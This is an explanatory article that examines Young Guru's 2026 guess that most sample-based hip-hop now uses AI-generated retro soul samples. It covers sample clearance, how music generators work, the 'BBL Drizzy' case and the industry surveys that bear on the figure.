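# Young Guru's claim that most sample-based hip-hop now uses AI-generated retro samples

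## What Young Guru said, and the terms needed to judge it

Sampling means taking a passage from one record and building another record around it. Hip-hop began that way, and many of its producers still work from old funk and soul. In March 2026 Rolling Stone reported that hip-hop producers now commonly generate such passages with artificial intelligence (AI) instead. It also reported that Young Guru, Jay-Z's long-time sound engineer, "guesses" that producers now use this method for "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop. The Verge (2026) quoted the passage on its running page of AI music news. Other sites retold it within days, mostly with less care.

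### Samples, copyrights and music generators

A producer who samples might take two bars of a 1972 soul record, loop them, raise the pitch, cut the loop into pieces and put new drums underneath. Sampling let people with a good ear and no instrument make hit songs, according to a Fortune (2023) article on Ice Cube's objections to AI. The same article reports that samples make up 95% of the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989), which would probably cost millions to make under today's rules.

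"Sample-based hip-hop" means hip-hop records whose backing tracks consist mainly of samples. Plenty of hip-hop is not sample-based, because many producers write their own parts on synthesizers and drum machines. More than half of sample-based hip-hop could therefore be a much smaller share of all hip-hop.

Two copyrights normally cover a record. One protects the composition, meaning the song's melody, harmony and words, and a music publisher usually controls it on the songwriters' behalf. The other protects the master recording, meaning a particular recorded performance of the song, and a record label usually owns it. If a second singer records the same song, the result is a new master recording of the same composition. A sample normally draws on both, since it takes its sound from the master recording and its notes from the composition.

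Sample clearance means getting permission from the owners of both the recording and the composition. The Ringer (2023) described it as complicated and potentially costly. The producer also has to hand over part of the new song's publishing income, and the owners may refuse. Some producers skip clearance and hope that nobody recognises the sample.

A music generator is an AI system that produces finished audio from a text description, lyrics or uploaded sound. Its developers train it on a large set of recordings, called the training data, and it produces new audio with similar characteristics. Suno and Udio are the best-known examples. The Verge reported that a group of Nashville songwriters uploaded a phone recording of a guitar and a voice to Suno and typed a few words asking for a 1990s country sound. Thirty seconds later they had two complete demos with drums, bass, electric guitars and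 backing harmonies. A hip-hop producer can type a description of early-1970s soul instead.

The AI music generator Suno announced in late February 2026 that it had two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. Subscribers can edit the generated tracks by hand.

An AI-generated retro sample is a passage generated with AI to sound like an old recording, usually soul or funk from the 1960s or 1970s, and then used in a new track. The generator produces an ordinary audio file, so a producer can sample it like any record. In an early public case, Drake sampled "BBL Drizzy" on "U My Everything". A comedian had made "BBL Drizzy" with AI as a joke song about Drake, and the producer Metro Boomin had remixed it to mock him. Fortune (2024) suggested that this made Drake, perhaps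 by accident, the first artist to clear a sample from an AI-generated track. The origin of that sample was widely known, whereas Guru's guess concerns records whose listeners mostly don't know where the samples came from.

### How a guess became a statistic

The passage that The Verge quoted makes two claims. The first is that hip-hop producers commonly "make funk and soul samples out of AI". The second is Guru's estimate that "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop now uses such samples, which Rolling Stone introduced with the verb "guesses". The quotation starts partway through a sentence, so it is unclear whether the first claim is the magazine's own finding or came from Guru. The passage gives no count of records, period of time or list of producers to support "more than half".

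Rolling Stone reported that producers were giving up both licensing original music and hiring musicians. Licence fees go to labels and publishers, and some of that money reaches the people who wrote and played the old records, while session fees go to musicians working today. A producer who used to hire a band to improvise something new in an old style owed nothing to the owners of old soul records, so switching to an AI generator takes no licence income from them. Guru's number could therefore be exactly right without half of all sample licences having disappeared.

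The Verge's introduction went a little further than the words it quoted, presenting Guru as believing that AI use is more widespread than anyone realizes. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, changed the claim more in its summary of the Rolling Stone report, *Insiders liken AI to "the Ozempic of the music industry"*, which says that Guru "estimates" the share. People usually take an estimate, unlike a guess, to rest on some calculation. The Decoder also specified soul records "from the 60s or 70s" and called their replacements "fictional retro samples", two details that are absent from the passage in The Verge.

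The Decoder stated the claim even more strongly elsewhere in the same article. In the list of key points at the top, it still attributed the number to Guru, but without describing it as a guess or estimate, and it mentioned only licensed recordings as being replaced, not hired musicians. In a heading further down, it wrote that more than half of sample-based hip-hop tracks "are reportedly AI-generated", which is a different claim. If a rapper writes and performs a verse over a generated two-bar loop, with drums that a producer programmed, most people would not call the track AI-generated.

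The loosest version of the claim came from a small news-summary site. Johnson (2026), in *Music Industry's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" AI Policy Hides Widespread Adoption*, wrote that more than half of sample-based hip-hop "now uses AI-generated content", a phrase that could cover almost anything. He dated the change to the past two years and gave a price for classic soul samples, but cited no source for either. The glossary under his article defines sampling as the way a language model picks its next word, which is the wrong meaning for an article about music and a reason to doubt the rest of it.

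These articles all repeat the same remark by Young Guru and add no evidence, so the figure is still one person's guess even if it appears in four places. The wording to cite is that he "guesses" it.

### What Guru is in a position to know

Young Guru's legal name is Gimel Keaton. By 2023 he had been Jay-Z's personal sound engineer for about 25 years, according to Okayplayer's 2023 interview *Young Guru, Hip-Hop's Tech-Forward Innovator, Shares His Concerns with AI*. He engineered Jay-Z's album *4:44*. He has also spoken often at New York University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and has lectured at Long Island University's Roc Nation School.

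An engineer records the vocals, balances the parts of a track and prepares it for release. He hears music before the public does, often with the sample on its own channel, and he can ask the producer where the sample came from. Guru also has experience with the older method of sampling existing records. When listeners complained that young producers were lazily recycling hits of the 2000s, he defended them on the grounds that he and his peers were sampling twenty-year-old records in 1994, according to HotNewHipHop. His teaching presumably brings him into contact with new producers whom an engineer of his standing might not otherwise meet.

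However, a loop usually reaches the engineer as an audio file, which need not carry any trace of how it was made. If the producer says nothing, Guru has only his ears and his suspicions to go on. The sessions around him also don't represent the whole genre. Artists at Jay-Z's level can pay for clearance and musicians, whereas an unknown producer with no budget has far more reason to generate samples. Guru may hear about that larger group, but nobody could sit in on enough of its sessions to know the proportion. In the Okayplayer interview, three years before his guess, he said he had not yet sat down and listened to much AI music, though he has had time to hear more since.

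In 2023, after someone released a fake Kendrick Lamar track, Young Guru wrote on Instagram that music had reached a "groundbreaking but dangerous moment". He objected mainly to misuse, writing, "It's not the tech, it's the evil that men do with the tech." Bras Nevares' *Young Guru Is "Scared" About A.I. Technology Following Fake Kendrick Lamar Track* reproduces the post at length. He later deleted it, as Passion of the Weiss' *The Time We Faced Doom* (2023) notes. A fake Jay-Z verse prompted a second warning, in which he conceded that nobody can stop the technology and called for a change in the law to protect people's voices. Complex's *Young Guru Shares Concern Over AI-Generated Jay-Z Verse* carries the text. The same year, the producer Timbaland proposed a tool that would let young rappers use the voices of dead stars. Guru called it "dangerous" and "corny" and said he would side with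 the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.

In 2025, Guru made another appeal, to Timbaland, who had co-founded a company called Stage Zero around an artificial singer, TaTa, whose music would come from Suno. Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) reported that Guru wrote to him on Instagram, "Your voice is powerful and way too important to do anything like this."

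Young Guru told Okayplayer, "I'm not anti-technology," and said that what matters is how people use it. He counted pitch correction as an early form of AI and had misgivings about that too, because it lets people who cannot sing sound like those who trained for years. He worried that newcomers would use AI as a substitute for expertise, while trained people use it as a supplement. All of these warnings were about imitated voices and invented performers, not generated samples, so he has no earlier guess about samples to compare with the one from 2026.

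It is hard to say whether a critic like Young Guru would overstate or understate the spread of AI. He might overstate it because a high figure makes the danger look urgent, which suits someone who wants new law. He had also predicted, in the Okayplayer interview, that a young producer would soon ask a machine in words for a bass line and a drum style, and people tend to see their predictions coming true. An engineer who expects AI may also mistake an obscure soul record he cannot place for AI output. He might understate it because producers who have read his posts have a good reason not to tell him what they use, and because he encounters little of the low-budget work where generators are most attractive. Nobody has measured these effects, and they do not obviously cancel out, so his views on AI make the number less certain but give no basis for adjusting it up or down.

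### A business that prefers not to ask

Guru's guess appeared in a Rolling Stone report which, according to The Decoder's summary, found that leading producers and songwriters were using music generators extensively and hiding it for fear of a backlash. They had seen the singer Teddy Swims draw heavy criticism after he admitted using AI. The songwriter Michelle Lewis said attitudes were more favorable in private. Songwriters like the tools because they can write alone, keep the whole copyright and avoid paying a producer.

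The Decoder reported that record labels had no software that could reliably detect AI music and relied on an "honor system". They took the word of whoever delivered the track, but the people best placed to disclose a generated sample stood to lose by doing so.

Other insiders also think AI use is widespread, though their claims are vaguer. The producer David Baron told Rolling Stone he was convinced that AI-generated music had already reached the Billboard charts. Another producer, whose credits include Janet Jackson and Beyoncé, has said that every session he attended recently had AI in it, according to a later item on The Verge's page. Mikey Shulman, Suno's chief executive, has repeated a description of his product as "the Ozempic of the music industry", after the weight-loss drug that many people take and few mention. His remark deserves less weight than the producers' accounts because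 he benefits if people believe everyone already uses Suno. "AI in the session" could also mean many things. In a survey by the audio company Sonarworks, most respondents used AI for technical jobs such as restoring damaged audio. None of this evidence shows how many hip-hop samples are AI-generated.

Some artists have begun to speak openly about AI since March. In August 2026 Dr. Dre said that he uses AI while making music (Stereogum, *Dr. Dre Explains Why He's Embracing AI In Music*, 2026). *26 Rappers on Using AI in Music* (Johri and Rivera, 2026) reports positions ranging from enthusiasm to outright rejection, with Tyga and Bryson Tiller among those in favour and Tyler, the Creator and SZA among those against. It also notes that Fenix Flexin at first indicated that "RUBBERZ", one of the summer's biggest songs, was not AI.

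Artists can still face harsh criticism after admitting they used AI. Tyga admitted to using it on his album *$tarface*, and the music publication Pitchfork gave the album 0.0 out of 10. Pitchfork had last given that score to a new album by a single artist in 2006, according to KVPR's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026). Such a response may discourage producers from disclosing AI-generated samples.

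## How producers obtain a vintage-sounding sample, with and without AI

A producer who wants a 1970s soul sample can take it from an old record, have musicians replay it, pay for new music in the old style, use a loop from a subscription library, or generate it with AI. If Young Guru's guess is right, more sample-based records now use AI than the other four methods combined. Those four still have musical advantages, and they differ widely in speed and in whose permission the producer needs.

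### Old records, musicians and loop libraries

Cutting up an old record begins with a search. Parker Thiessen, a musician in Edmonton, looks through thrift shops and the dollar bins of record stores. Travis John, who makes experimental hip-hop in Toronto, searches YouTube. Rancic interviewed both of them in *What Does Sampling Mean in An Era of Instant Music Generation?* Thiessen described listening with one ear for pleasure and the other for a spot where a single instrument comes in. Such a bare part is easy to reuse because it has no singing or drums to clash with the new ones. Once the producer has found a passage, looping it and fitting it to the new track is fairly quick.

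Finding an old recording to sample can take minutes or months, and clearing it may take longer. The producer gets the sound of particular people playing in a particular room, plus whatever the old song means to listeners. *AI-generated 'BBL Drizzy' started as a Drake joke* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that the artist manager Niki Zahedi thinks AI could remove many of the difficulties of clearance, but not for the many samples that come from famous songs. A generator can replace an obscure guitar figure much more easily than a hit chorus, which works as a sample because people recognise it.

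In a replay, musicians perform the old passage again, and an engineer tries to match the instruments, microphones and tape sound of the original. This can easily take a day in the studio if there are horns or strings. The producer needs permission for the composition but not for the master recording, because the new track contains none of the original recording. A replay also puts every instrument on its own channel, so the producer can drop the strings or change the bass line. The feel is hard to reproduce, and a good band can play all the right notes and still not sound like the record.

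Musicians can also write something new that only sounds old. Some producers hire a band to improvise in the style of 1972, then sample the results. Others buy from "loop producers", who make short passages for better-known producers, often within a day. If the new part copies no existing song, only the people who made it have to approve its use. They may want a fee, a share of the new song's publishing income, or both. According to the music lawyer Uwonda Carter, a loop producer gets 5% to 10% of the producer's side of the publishing, and sometimes more. She thinks free AI music could hurt these suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Drake's latest hit samples AI-generated music*. Rolling Stone's statement that hip-hop producers were no longer hiring musicians could refer to replays or to original sessions like these.

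Loop libraries are the quickest way to get a recording of human playing. Splice, a subscription service, offers millions of short recordings, and in April 2026 it released a test version of a plugin that makes them available inside the software producers use to assemble their tracks. Users can search by describing a sound in words or by submitting part of the track they are working on. They can hear the results in time with their own music and drag one in. The licence is royalty-free, so the producer needs no further permission. The drawback is that every other subscriber can use the same loop.

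Splice addresses that problem with Variations, a feature that itself uses AI. It generates five new versions of a library recording in the key, tempo and complexity the producer chooses, according to MusicRadar's *Splice launches generative AI tools that fairly compensate sample creators*. Splice says it trained the system on licensed material. It pays the maker of the original recording when a user takes that recording, and again when the user downloads a variation. Users may release the results commercially, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Splice launches AI tools that compensate sample creators*. A retro guitar loop made this way is an AI alteration of a human performance, so anyone checking Guru's figure would have to decide whether to count it as AI-generated.

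### How a music generator produces audio

Digital audio is a list of numbers. A CD holds 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second for each of its two channels, which is more than an AI model can easily handle one by one. Developers therefore first train a program that compresses audio into a much shorter code and can turn the code back into sound. In MusicGen, a research system that Meta published in 2023, one second of music becomes 50 steps of four code numbers each, or 200 numbers.

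The generator works on this code. MusicGen produces the code much as a chatbot writes text. Its developers trained the model on many recordings with written descriptions, and it learned from these which code numbers tend to follow which others. Given a new description, it calculates the odds for the next numbers, picks them partly at random, and repeats this until the passage is complete. Other systems use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description, until music remains. Suno and Udio have published few details of their designs.

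With either method, the software generates audio using numerical settings that, through training, reflect patterns across many recordings, such as how a bass line moves against a kick drum or how strings sound on worn tape. It does not search for an old soul record and paste in a piece of it, but the output can still come very close to one particular record. Generation involves random choices, so the same description produces a different piece of music each time.

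### From a typed description to a loop

At Suno's headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, two people typed the words Afrobeat, flute and drums with a tempo of 90 beats per minute, then refined the resulting track with editing tools (WBUR, 2026). Someone who wanted a soul sample might ask for a slow ballad from 1971 with electric piano, muted guitar and strings, taped in a small room. The description of the recording matters because much of what makes a loop sound old is hiss, dull treble and slightly overloaded tape.

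A producer can write the lyrics, let the AI software write them, or ask for an instrumental. An instrumental leaves room for the rapper, while a sung phrase gives the producer a voice to speed up and chop, a familiar sound in hip-hop since the early 2000s. Whether a person wrote the lyrics can also affect who owns the result.

Producers who use AI spend most of their effort choosing from what it generates. Suno advertises up to 500 songs a month on its Pro plan, according to Rancic, so a producer can generate dozens of versions, discard nearly all of them and keep two bars from one. A song with a bad second verse is still useful if the introduction is good.

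Newer features give the producer more control. Scientific American reported that Suno markets its Suno Studio as able to generate instrument tracks that match an existing piece in style, key and tempo. A producer could start with finished drums and ask for a horn part to go over them. Suno 5.5, a 2026 version, lets users put their own voices into songs, according to The Decoder, so a producer could also be the singer on a sample that sounds like an old soul record. Producers also need a service that lets them download the audio. Udio turned off downloads in October 2025 when it settled a lawsuit with Universal Music, which made it much less useful for sampling than it had been in 2024.

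If the generator delivers a finished mix, the producer next uses stem-separation software to split it into its parts. The producer might discard the generated drums, keep the electric piano and strings, and program a new beat underneath. Producers use the same kind of software to take old records apart. Stem separation, which itself relies on AI, was among the common uses of AI in the Sonarworks survey of more than 1,100 producers, engineers and songwriters.

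After that, the producer cuts and loops the passage as if it came from a vinyl record. Speeding it up raises the pitch, as when a 33 rpm record plays at 45. The producer can also filter out the treble and add crackle. The whole job might take ten minutes or a long evening. No label or publisher has to approve it first, though it is less clear whether the law gives the producer that much freedom.

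### "BBL Drizzy", from joke to sample

The best-documented example is "BBL Drizzy", a song made with AI by Willonius Hatcher, a comedian who performs as King Willonius. In April 2024, during a feud between Drake and Kendrick Lamar, the rapper Rick Ross claimed that Drake had had a Brazilian butt lift, or BBL, a cosmetic operation. Hatcher was making a film for a 48-hour AI festival when he saw the phrase "BBL Drizzy" trending. He wrote lyrics, ran them through a music generator, made cover art with another AI tool and posted the song. It was his second song made with AI, and the whole process took "10, 15 minutes", he said in HOT 97's *‘BBL Drizzy’ Creator King Willonius On AI & Black Music*.

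Hatcher used Udio, whose test version had come out only days before Ross made his claim, according to TNW's *Want to go viral?* (2025). He has described the work as both quick and laborious. In the interview *Metro Boomin Couldnt Have Made BBL Drizzy Without This Comedian*, he described "a lot of trial and error" with the prompts and said he listened to each result and rejected what he disliked. TNW reported that he tried various songs before settling on 1970s soul. However, he said in HYFIN's *The story behind King Willonius and his AI hit, BBL Drizzy* (2024) that the viral version was only his second attempt. Two attempts would fit easily into a quarter of an hour, so perhaps he made most of the other versions afterwards.

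Hatcher wrote all the words to "BBL Drizzy". He imagined a singer celebrating his own operation, and he says AI would never have come up with "thicker than a Snicker". Udio generated the voice, melody and instruments, according to Flip the Media's *Did Metro Boomin create BBL Drizzy*. HOT 97 compared the result to David Ruffin of the Motown group the Temptations. Hatcher said in *BBL Drizzy may be the most widely celebrated example yet* that he would have needed a soul singer, musicians and studio time to make the song the traditional way, and would have "completely missed the moment" before anyone had mixed it.

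On May 5 the producer Metro Boomin posted a beat built on a sped-up version of the song and offered $10,000 and a free beat for the best verse over it, Roytburg reported. Hatcher recognised his own lyrics. According to Flip the Media, Metro Boomin had not known that the music was AI-generated. He can hardly have taken it for an old record, since the lyrics were about that spring's feud, but he apparently assumed that a person had sung it. Guru's remark concerns producers who generate samples on purpose. Others may sample AI-generated music by accident, and a full count of records with AI-generated samples would have to include theirs.

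Sexyy Red and Drake released "U My Everything" on May 24, with Drake rapping over the song that mocked him. Metro Boomin's version had never reached the streaming services, so press reports treated "U My Everything" as the first official release with an AI-generated sample and the first to clear one. The lawyers finished the deal only after the song was out. According to Roytburg, Hatcher received a cash advance and a share of the publishing income for the lyrics, the part of the sample he wrote himself.

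### Why soul might suit a generator

Hip-hop producers have sampled soul for decades, so it makes sense that they ask AI generators for it. Hatcher also thinks the public misses that sound and the energy around it. It is less clear whether generators make 1960s and 1970s soul better than they make other music, and the explanations below are conjecture.

The amount of training data is one possible factor, but it explains little by itself, because Suno's training data presumably contains plenty of rock and country as well as soul. Suno has said that it trained on "essentially all music files on the Internet", according to Rancic, and Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* reported a leak showing that the company used over two million music clips.

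The consistency of the records may matter more. Labels such as Motown and Stax recorded many hits with the same house musicians in the same rooms, which gave their records a shared sound. A model that learns from repeated patterns should reproduce that sound more easily than a style in which every record is different.

A vintage sound may also hide flaws in generated audio, which can include smeared cymbals or a slightly metallic voice. A listener who expects a worn 1970s recording will probably attribute them to the tape. Sampling hides more of them, because the producer uses only the best few seconds and alters even those.

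There is some evidence that AI music generators are not especially good at soul compared with other styles. Hatcher made country, Afrobeats and yacht rock versions of "BBL Drizzy" and thought the song worked in every one. Songwriters in Nashville use Suno for country demos. Generators may be good at many kinds of popular music, in which case producers' taste would explain why so much generated soul appears in hip-hop. A blind test comparing generated soul with generated music in other styles would help settle this.

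### Is it the same craft?

Dr. Dre told the New York Times in August 2026 that opponents of AI sound like people who would have been against the drum machine or the synthesizer, and that only those "who have trouble creating" see AI as a threat. Johri and Rivera quote the remarks at length. The history of hip-hop gives him some support. In a 2023 interview with Okayplayer, Young Guru recalled that critics once dismissed the genre as cutting and pasting by people who played no instruments. He also conceded that listeners care about the song and not about how it was made.

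However, a drum machine plays a pattern that a person programs, while someone who types a description of a soul ballad doesn't choose its chords, melody or bass line. When the rapper Tyga compared AI with the pitch-correction software Auto-Tune, Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not “Just Like AutoTune”* similarly replied that Auto-Tune still needs a human singer. This is a good reply to people who present a whole generated song as their own work, but it is less effective against sampling, because a producer who loops a 1972 record didn't choose those notes either. Producers who sample have always put their creativity into selecting and rearranging, and they can do both with generated music.

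Dre has also described using AI for something other than generating samples. He uses it to see what it would do with something he has just made, though TechRadar's *'I'm embracing it'* noted that he gave no details. In Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, Timbaland calls AI an assistant that shows him new ways to arrange his drums. Tyga comes closer, since he says AI helped create guitar solos and 1980s synthesizer sounds on *$tarface*, while the writing and vocals were his. These statements confirm that well-known hip-hop producers and artists use AI, but none of them describes generating soul or funk passages to sample, which is the practice Guru was guessing about.

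*West Coast Rap Legend Trashes Any Artist Using AI in Their Music* (Catlin, 2026) reports that DJ Quik, a Los Angeles rapper and producer of Dre's generation, called generative AI in music "a total violation of culture". He objects partly to its quality, because he has noticed AI mispronouncing words and doubts that a computer could have his nuances. That criticism will date quickly, and the point about pronunciation doesn't apply to an instrumental loop. He also calls it appropriation to recreate people who are still here and working, an objection that better software makes stronger. Quik says he would take bad human material over good AI material.

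Appropriation is an especially sensitive issue with funk and soul, which Black musicians created and often earned little from. Hearing Things' *Attention Hip-Hop*, a critic's attack on rap stars who embrace AI, mentions FN Meka, an AI-generated rapper that Capitol Records signed in 2022 and dropped two weeks later after a backlash. Critics accused its makers of profiting from Black culture while shortchanging Black people. A generated soul band is open to the same accusation, although FN Meka was an invented performer and not a sample.

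Hatcher takes the opposite view, telling HOT 97 that "AI is reparations" because it lets Black creators without money or contacts make work that the industry would never have paid for. Rancic doubts that anyone needed AI for this, and names Metro Boomin and Soulja Boy among the many musicians who started out on pirated copies of the music program FL Studio. That is a fair point about beats, but FL Studio could not have given Hatcher a soul singer and a band in 15 minutes. Hatcher is also concerned with newcomers who cannot afford to hire musicians, while the critics are worried about the musicians themselves.

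Samplers who reject AI generation talk mostly about the search for sounds. John told Rancic that "the greatest joy" is finding a sound that perfectly fits something he has written about, and that reducing this to a website subscription is "disgusting". Thiessen feels a kinship with a stranger when he recognises an obscure sample, since the other person must have followed the same path to it. A generated loop cannot give him that feeling because it has no earlier record to recognise. Rancic also cites complaints from Suno and Udio users that different requests produced nearly the same song, though a few forum posts are weak evidence. The link to a real record matters less to producers who disguise their samples.

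The producer Othello Beats, who has worked with Pop Smoke and Meek Mill, accepts that human producers also copy old songs and "flip" them. But he told Roytburg that he worries about the scale of AI copying, because a computer can scan almost every song in the world. Kenny Beats is far more hostile. He said in an interview that he hated Suno and everything it stood for, and invited its staff and "AI creators" to fight him in New York, as Catlin (2026) reported on December 1 in *Hip-Hop Producer Kenny Beats Challenges AI Music CEO to a Fight*. He had earlier accused the company of stealing from struggling musicians, after his collaborator SZA learned that it had trained on 238 of her songs. He objects to how Suno obtained its training data and to what it does to musicians' livelihoods, so his objection would apply to a two-bar loop as much as to a whole song.

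Guru's artistic objections go back to a project he saw at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in about 2014. Researchers were feeding a computer the history of jazz so that someone could ask it for a new piece that was, say, 20 percent Thelonious Monk and 30 percent John Coltrane. He found this technically amazing, but he told Okayplayer that a human pianist never presses every key with the same force, and that computerized music sounds robotic without that variation. Generators that learn from recordings can now imitate uneven playing, so this argument is weaker than it was in 2023. He also asked where anything new would come from if people only fed computers old music. That is a serious objection to AI-generated retro samples, but it also applies to a loop from a real 1972 record.

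## Testing the estimate of "more than half"

By "more than half" of sample-based hip-hop, Young Guru may have meant half of all the beats producers make, the songs they release, major-label songs only, chart entries, or streams. It is also unclear which songs he would count as using AI. A loose test is whether a song contains any generated sound. A stricter test is whether its main loop came from a music generator. An even stricter test is whether that loop replaced an old record the producer would otherwise have licensed.

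### One catalogue, many percentages

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Ten producers each release one sample-based song in the same year, and the songs get 100 million streams in total.

| Song | Label | Streams (millions) | Source of the main loop | What the generator replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, charted | 50 | Cleared soul record | Nothing |
| 2 | Major, charted | 20 | Cleared soul record, with generated strings behind it | Nothing (the strings were an extra) |
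| 3 | Major | 12 | Generator | A licensed record |
| 4 | Major | 8 | Replay by hired musicians | Nothing |
| 5 | Independent | 4 | Generator | A library loop |
| 6 | Independent | 2 | Generator | Hired musicians |
| 7 | Independent | 1 | Generator | A library loop |
| 8 | Independent | 1 | Generator | An old record used without permission |
| 9 | Independent | 1 | Generator | A library loop |
| 10 | Independent | 1 | Loop library | Nothing |

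The same producers made 90 beats that they never released. Of these, 75 contain some generated sound and 70 have a generated main loop. In four of them, the loop replaced a record that the producer would have licensed. The share of "AI" music in this invented catalogue is then as follows.

| Total | Any generated sound | Generated main loop | Loop that replaced a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 beats | 82% | 76% | 5% |
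| Ten released songs | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Four major-label songs | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Two chart entries | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Streams | 41% | 21% | 12% |

Guru's claim would be true of this catalogue if he meant beats or released songs, unless he was counting only lost licences. It would be false by every other measure. This pattern depends on the example's assumption that producers with little money use generators most. That is plausible, but if hitmakers used them most, the streams row would show the highest figures.

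His remark most naturally refers to released songs with an AI-generated main loop, since an engineer mostly works on songs that somebody intends to release. Rolling Stone wrote of producers giving up hired musicians as well as licences, so counting only songs that would otherwise have licensed a sample would be too narrow. A faint generated string part in the background is hardly enough to say that a song "is now made this way".

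The total also depends on the definition of sampling. If sampling strictly means taking sound from an existing record, most generated loops are not samples, and the share Guru describes would be close to zero. His remark makes sense only if songs with generated loops count as sample-based, but then generators can increase the total. Suppose 1,000 songs a year use old records, and generators then add 1,100 songs by producers who used to write their own parts. Generated loops would then account for 52% of sample-based hip-hop, even though the number of songs using old records had not changed.

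Many producers could have come to samples this way, because mainstream rap had largely moved away from them. The music critic Simon Reynolds (2023) wrote that hip-hop built on old records became "a niche underground aesthetic" in the 2000s and 2010s. He thought Kanye West was probably the only major mainstream rap artist then who still based his music on recognisable samples. He also thought trap, which relies on programmed parts, rarely used them. He would have missed heavily disguised samples, but his account suggests that sample-based songs were a fairly small part of mainstream rap before AI generators arrived.

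### What streaming services and sample databases count

Regular counts published by the French streaming service Deezer show that AI music can make up a much larger share of the tracks delivered to a service than of its streams. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of everything delivered to it on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

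Deezer's "more than half" counts tracks of every genre that are AI-generated from start to finish, so it neither supports nor contradicts Guru's claim about samples in hip-hop. The company believes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, and it found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. A song in which a person raps over a generated soul loop is not fully AI-generated, so it falls outside the count. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that songs made with some AI assistance are harder to detect, and the company's new filter for AI music will not cover them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

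Deezer also looked at the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track, whereas 74% of the streaming users in a separate survey thought they had none. Listeners evidently miss much of the AI music they hear. But someone with one such track in a playlist of a thousand counts toward the 57%, so the figure doesn't show how common AI music is, let alone how common generated samples are.

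Databases such as WhoSampled cover sample-based hip-hop, but they only link a new song to the older record it samples. If a producer generates a loop with AI and never releases it separately, there is no older record to link to. "BBL Drizzy" is an exception because Hatcher had released it as a song before anyone sampled it.

A missing database entry doesn't show that a sample is AI-generated, either. The Ringer reported in 2023 that an online group of sample hunters had grown past 2,100 members, and that several hundred more samples had come to light within months. Anyone who had taken the missing entries as a sign of AI would have been wrong about all of those songs.

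A database could still set an upper limit on Guru's figure. Someone would need to pick 100 recent sample-based songs at random, without consulting the database, and then check how many of their main loops the hunters had traced to an old recording. If they had traced 60, at most 40 songs could have a generated main loop, and Guru would be wrong. If they had traced only 20, the share could be anything from zero to 80%. Hunters presumably concentrate on well-known songs, so this method would work better for hits than for obscure releases. A count of how many hits contain samples would be less useful, because it would give only the denominator, and only for hits.

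### The Sonarworks survey

The Decoder reported Guru's figure alongside the Sonarworks survey, which found much more modest use of AI. Sonarworks, which sells software that corrects the sound of speakers and headphones, paid for the survey and had the recording magazine Sound On Sound carry it out. The company also sells an AI singer called VoiceAI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

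Sonarworks says the 1,194 respondents were 43% producers, 21% audio engineers and 14% songwriters, with the rest including sound designers and educators. In *AI & Music Tech In 2026*, Inglis reports that over 70% were working professionals with more than ten years' experience, and says this makes him confident that the results are representative. But experienced people can be just as unrepresentative as beginners. The respondents chose themselves by answering Sound On Sound's open invitation to a survey of five to eight minutes, with a prize draw for headphones (*Sonarworks & SOS AI Survey*). A teenager who makes beats in a bedroom probably never saw the invitation.

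The survey asked how much people used AI, which tools they used, what held them back, whether they would tell others, which skills would keep their value and which genres AI could most easily imitate. Owsinski reports in *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech* that about 21% called themselves regular users and almost 49% were still experimenting. These two groups make up the seven in ten that The Decoder reported. Fewer than 20% had no interest in AI tools.

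Most of this use was technical. Audio restoration was the most common at 58%, followed by mixing assistants (38%) and automated mastering (34%), which prepares a finished mix for release. Composition tools, the closest category to generating a sample, were at 20.9%, but that figure probably includes programs that suggest chords or melodies without producing finished audio. More than a quarter of respondents said the AI tools they had tried were not yet good enough for professional work.

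Hip-hop was a minor part of the survey. Respondents could name up to three main genres, and the most common answers were rock and pop (about 45%), electronic music (38%), and ambient music and film or game scores (about 24% each), so fewer than 24% named hip-hop. Respondents considered hip-hop much less vulnerable to AI than dance music or mainstream pop, because rappers are hard to replace. That may be true, but Guru was talking about the loop a rapper performs over, and few listeners know or care who plays it.

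### Surveys closer to sampling

Tracklib, a company that sells pre-cleared samples, surveyed its social media followers, a more relevant group because many of them presumably sample. *Music Producers & AI 2025* drew 1,734 responses in October 2025, and 32% of respondents said they used AI in their productions. Of those users, 75% used it for stem separation, 54% for mastering, and about 31% to generate "elements", meaning parts of a song. Those who generated elements were therefore about 10% of all respondents (0.32 × 0.31).

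According to Tracklib's press release (2025), 6% of producers use fully generative tools such as prompt-based song creation. In the report's chart, however, the 6% appears to be a share of AI users, which would be only 2% of producers. Tracklib benefits if producers prefer real records, and the followers it surveyed may well be more attached to real records than most producers are. Even so, at least 47% of them named hip-hop among the genres that AI would affect most within two years, a much gloomier view than that of the Sonarworks respondents.

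Two surveys by companies that sell AI tools found higher use. For one of them, Moises, which makes an AI app for musicians, and the research firm Water & Music questioned 1,525 musicians in late 2025. About 80% of the musicians came from Moises' own users and followers. *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), the resulting report, found that 67% had used AI for music in the past year. Among those users, 40% had generated an accompaniment or backing track and 24% a full song, or about 27% and 16% of everyone asked. Some of the backing tracks were surely for practice, since the most common benefit people reported was learning more songs. Professionals (78%) were more likely than hobbyists (60%) to use AI, so the low figures elsewhere are unlikely to come simply from asking too many professionals.

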